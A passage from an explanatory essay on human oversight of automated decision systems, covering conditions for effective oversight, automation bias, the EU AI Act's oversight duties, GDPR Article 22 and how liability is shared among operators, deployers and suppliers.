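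The EDPS also warns organisations not to use a human overseer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. A named person can be a useful point of contact without being the only one penalised for an error. Much of the conflict between the two arguments disappears once an organisation treats redress for the job seeker and punishment for the adviser as separate questions.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

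Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to test whether an overseer has a real role. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
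- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. When several people meet the conditions for the same risk, they share the responsibility.

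If this is right, Elish's critics and supporters should both want overseers to have power, knowledge and self-control. An overseer who lacks any of these does not deserve the blame for an error and can't provide the protection that justified having an overseer. The Polish advisers whose managers prohibited overrides lacked causal power, so it was unfair to blame them for errors, and they could not provide redress.

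The Uber operator had causal power, because the brake and steering wheel worked. The operator could also see the road, although the car gave no useful warning. It is less clear that the operator had self-control. Sterz and colleagues say that oversight becomes ineffective if supervising autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. That might excuse an operator who daydreamed, but it is a weaker excuse for one who chose to watch a video.

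Under these conditions, responsibility can also differ between cases in the same shift. In the earlier airport example, a scanner produces 15 results a minute and an officer with a veto can check only ten. The officer might be responsible for an error among those ten, but nobody could expect them to know about the other five, so responsibility for those bags lies with whoever set the pace.

Sterz and colleagues define the second condition, epistemic access, as having sufficient knowledge. Taken literally, this would let operators escape responsibility through carelessness, since an officer who never looks at the images doesn't know that a label is wrong. It makes more sense to ask what the officer could reasonably have found out.

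The four conditions are also deliberately vague. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough. They warn against using their definition of responsibility as a model for the law. An investigator can use the conditions to organise the evidence about an accident, but still has to decide whether ten seconds and a blurred image were enough.

### Carelessness and deference

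In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish two kinds of error that seem to deserve different criticism. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the machine without consulting easily available evidence, which they consider plausibly negligent. In strong automation bias, the operator knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They describe this as deference and object that the operator gives up their own judgement despite having a duty to use it.

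The division leaves out operators who look at the evidence without taking it in, as some students in Manzey and colleagues' study apparently did. These operators are not negligent in the ordinary sense, because they consulted the evidence, and they do not knowingly defer to the classifier. An organisation that disciplined them for failing to check would be punishing people who had done what it asked.

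Participants in Hua and colleagues' study would often have been right to defer to the face recognition system, and an error that results from a sensible policy of deferring is a weak basis for blame.

Jovchevski and colleagues also describe an early flight simulation in which a checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. Each pilot could have looked at the other instruments, but when a change of checklist triples the error rate among trained professionals, whoever chose the checklist shares the responsibility. Jovchevski and colleagues likewise think that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias.

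### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, law enforcement and biometrics. It divides the duties for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

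- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its outputs correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- stop it safely.

These requirements do not favour one arrangement. A provider could offer a suggestion the operator can disregard, a prompt the operator can refuse or a countdown the operator can stop. The oversight has to be effective in the particular setting, so a veto window that is too short to use should not meet the requirements.

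The provision on automation bias requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but doesn't require overseers to be free of it. Awareness has limited effects, as the lesson given to Skitka's students showed. A provider that adds a warning to its manual may therefore satisfy the wording without improving accuracy much.

Sterz and colleagues find that most of the list matches their conditions, although little in it corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They criticise it for mixing a concrete stop button with a vague demand for understanding, and for singling out automation bias when tiredness, motivation and other biases also matter. It also requires overseers to understand the system's outputs but does not mention its inputs. An officer who doesn't know that a scanner received only one blurred image may trust its label too much.

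The original text in the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish job centres would have struggled to meet that standard. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present certain risks, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Those logs could help an investigator work out who did what.

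Neither article places the main legal duties on the individual overseer. An employee may still face criminal charges, a negligence claim or discipline at work under other rules, as the Uber operator did in the United States.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the EU has postponed the parts of the Act that contain both articles. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The first, on quality management, was published only in October 2026.

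### Two people for a biometric match

The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This amounts to a consent arrangement with at least two approvers, and a veto arrangement would not meet the requirement.

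The second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 40% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of right ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both accept only 16% of wrong matches, but they also both accept only 81% of right ones. If the same blurred photograph misleads both, they may both accept almost 40% of wrong matches. Two people who see each other's answers are more likely to err together, so it matters that they check matches separately.

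The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception could remove the second check where an error would do the most harm.

### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

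An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee sign off each output. Chiodo and colleagues cite European guidance that a decision falls outside the article only if human oversight is meaningful. Even an arrangement in which the classifier only makes suggestions may fall under it. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculated credit scores, and lenders decided whether to grant loans. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

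Under the ruling, the operator's actual influence matters more than their formal position, much as it does in the calculations of causal responsibility. But a low override rate doesn't prove that a lender failed to think, because the scores may be accurate. Inserting a few scores known to be wrong and counting how many the staff reject would provide better evidence.

The EU is revising its data protection law. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed on a position. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council then had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the changes were not yet law.

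### How the set-up affects legal responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues argue that lawmakers pay too little attention to the different ways a person can take part in a decision. They borrow a concept from the theory of computation, the oracle machine, which can pause and put a question to an outside source. In their model, the person is that source. A question is "real" if the answer can change which final results are possible, not counting the option to stop without any result. This gives three set-ups:

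| Set-up | Real questions | Example in route planning |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The driver picks from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The driver and the program work out the route together |

In a suggestion arrangement, the operator chooses the category, so the operator's role is an endpoint action. Under consent and veto, the operator can only let the output through or block it, so both can be trivial monitoring. Baum and Laux instead place the decisive change between consent and veto, rather than between suggestion and consent.

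With a two-category classifier, blocking one result may produce the other. If an officer refuses to confirm "dangerous" and the bag then goes to the passenger, the officer has effectively classified it as clear. So the arrangement depends on what happens after a refusal as well as on which buttons the officer has.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring cannot count as "meaningful" or "effective" oversight under the GDPR and the AI Act, and they want the law to encourage involved interaction. The first claim seems too strong for the AI Act, which lists a stop button among its measures. An operator who stops a missile in time has acted effectively, even though they could not choose another target.

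They also describe a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. When a program asks a person many questions, the answers reveal more of how it reached its result, but the person's and the machine's contributions are mixed, so it is harder to tell which caused an error. When the person only approves the result at the end, their contribution is easy to identify, but the machine's reasoning stays hidden.

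An organisation could often reduce this trade-off, which they call unavoidable, by recording every answer and rerunning the program with one answer changed. If the result stays wrong whatever the person says, that answer was not the cause. This would not work if the program gives different results each time or if later questions depend on earlier answers in complicated ways.

A single approval is also easy to trace, but it is not a fair basis for blame. It shows who gave it, not whether that person had the time or information to refuse. Chiodo and colleagues accept this and argue that courts should not hold an operator solely liable for failures the company helped cause, unless the operator was malicious or seriously negligent.

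When nobody can separate the causes, they look to British claims by workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

The comparison is limited because a court can estimate exposure from years of employment, but has no similarly simple way to measure how much an operator, a supplier and a deployer each contributed to one wrong label. Proportional liability can also leave a victim without full compensation if one of the parties cannot pay. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later in 2006, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer, which could then seek contributions from the others. A similar rule for classifiers would let the injured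 person claim the full amount from the company and leave the company and its supplier to argue about their shares.
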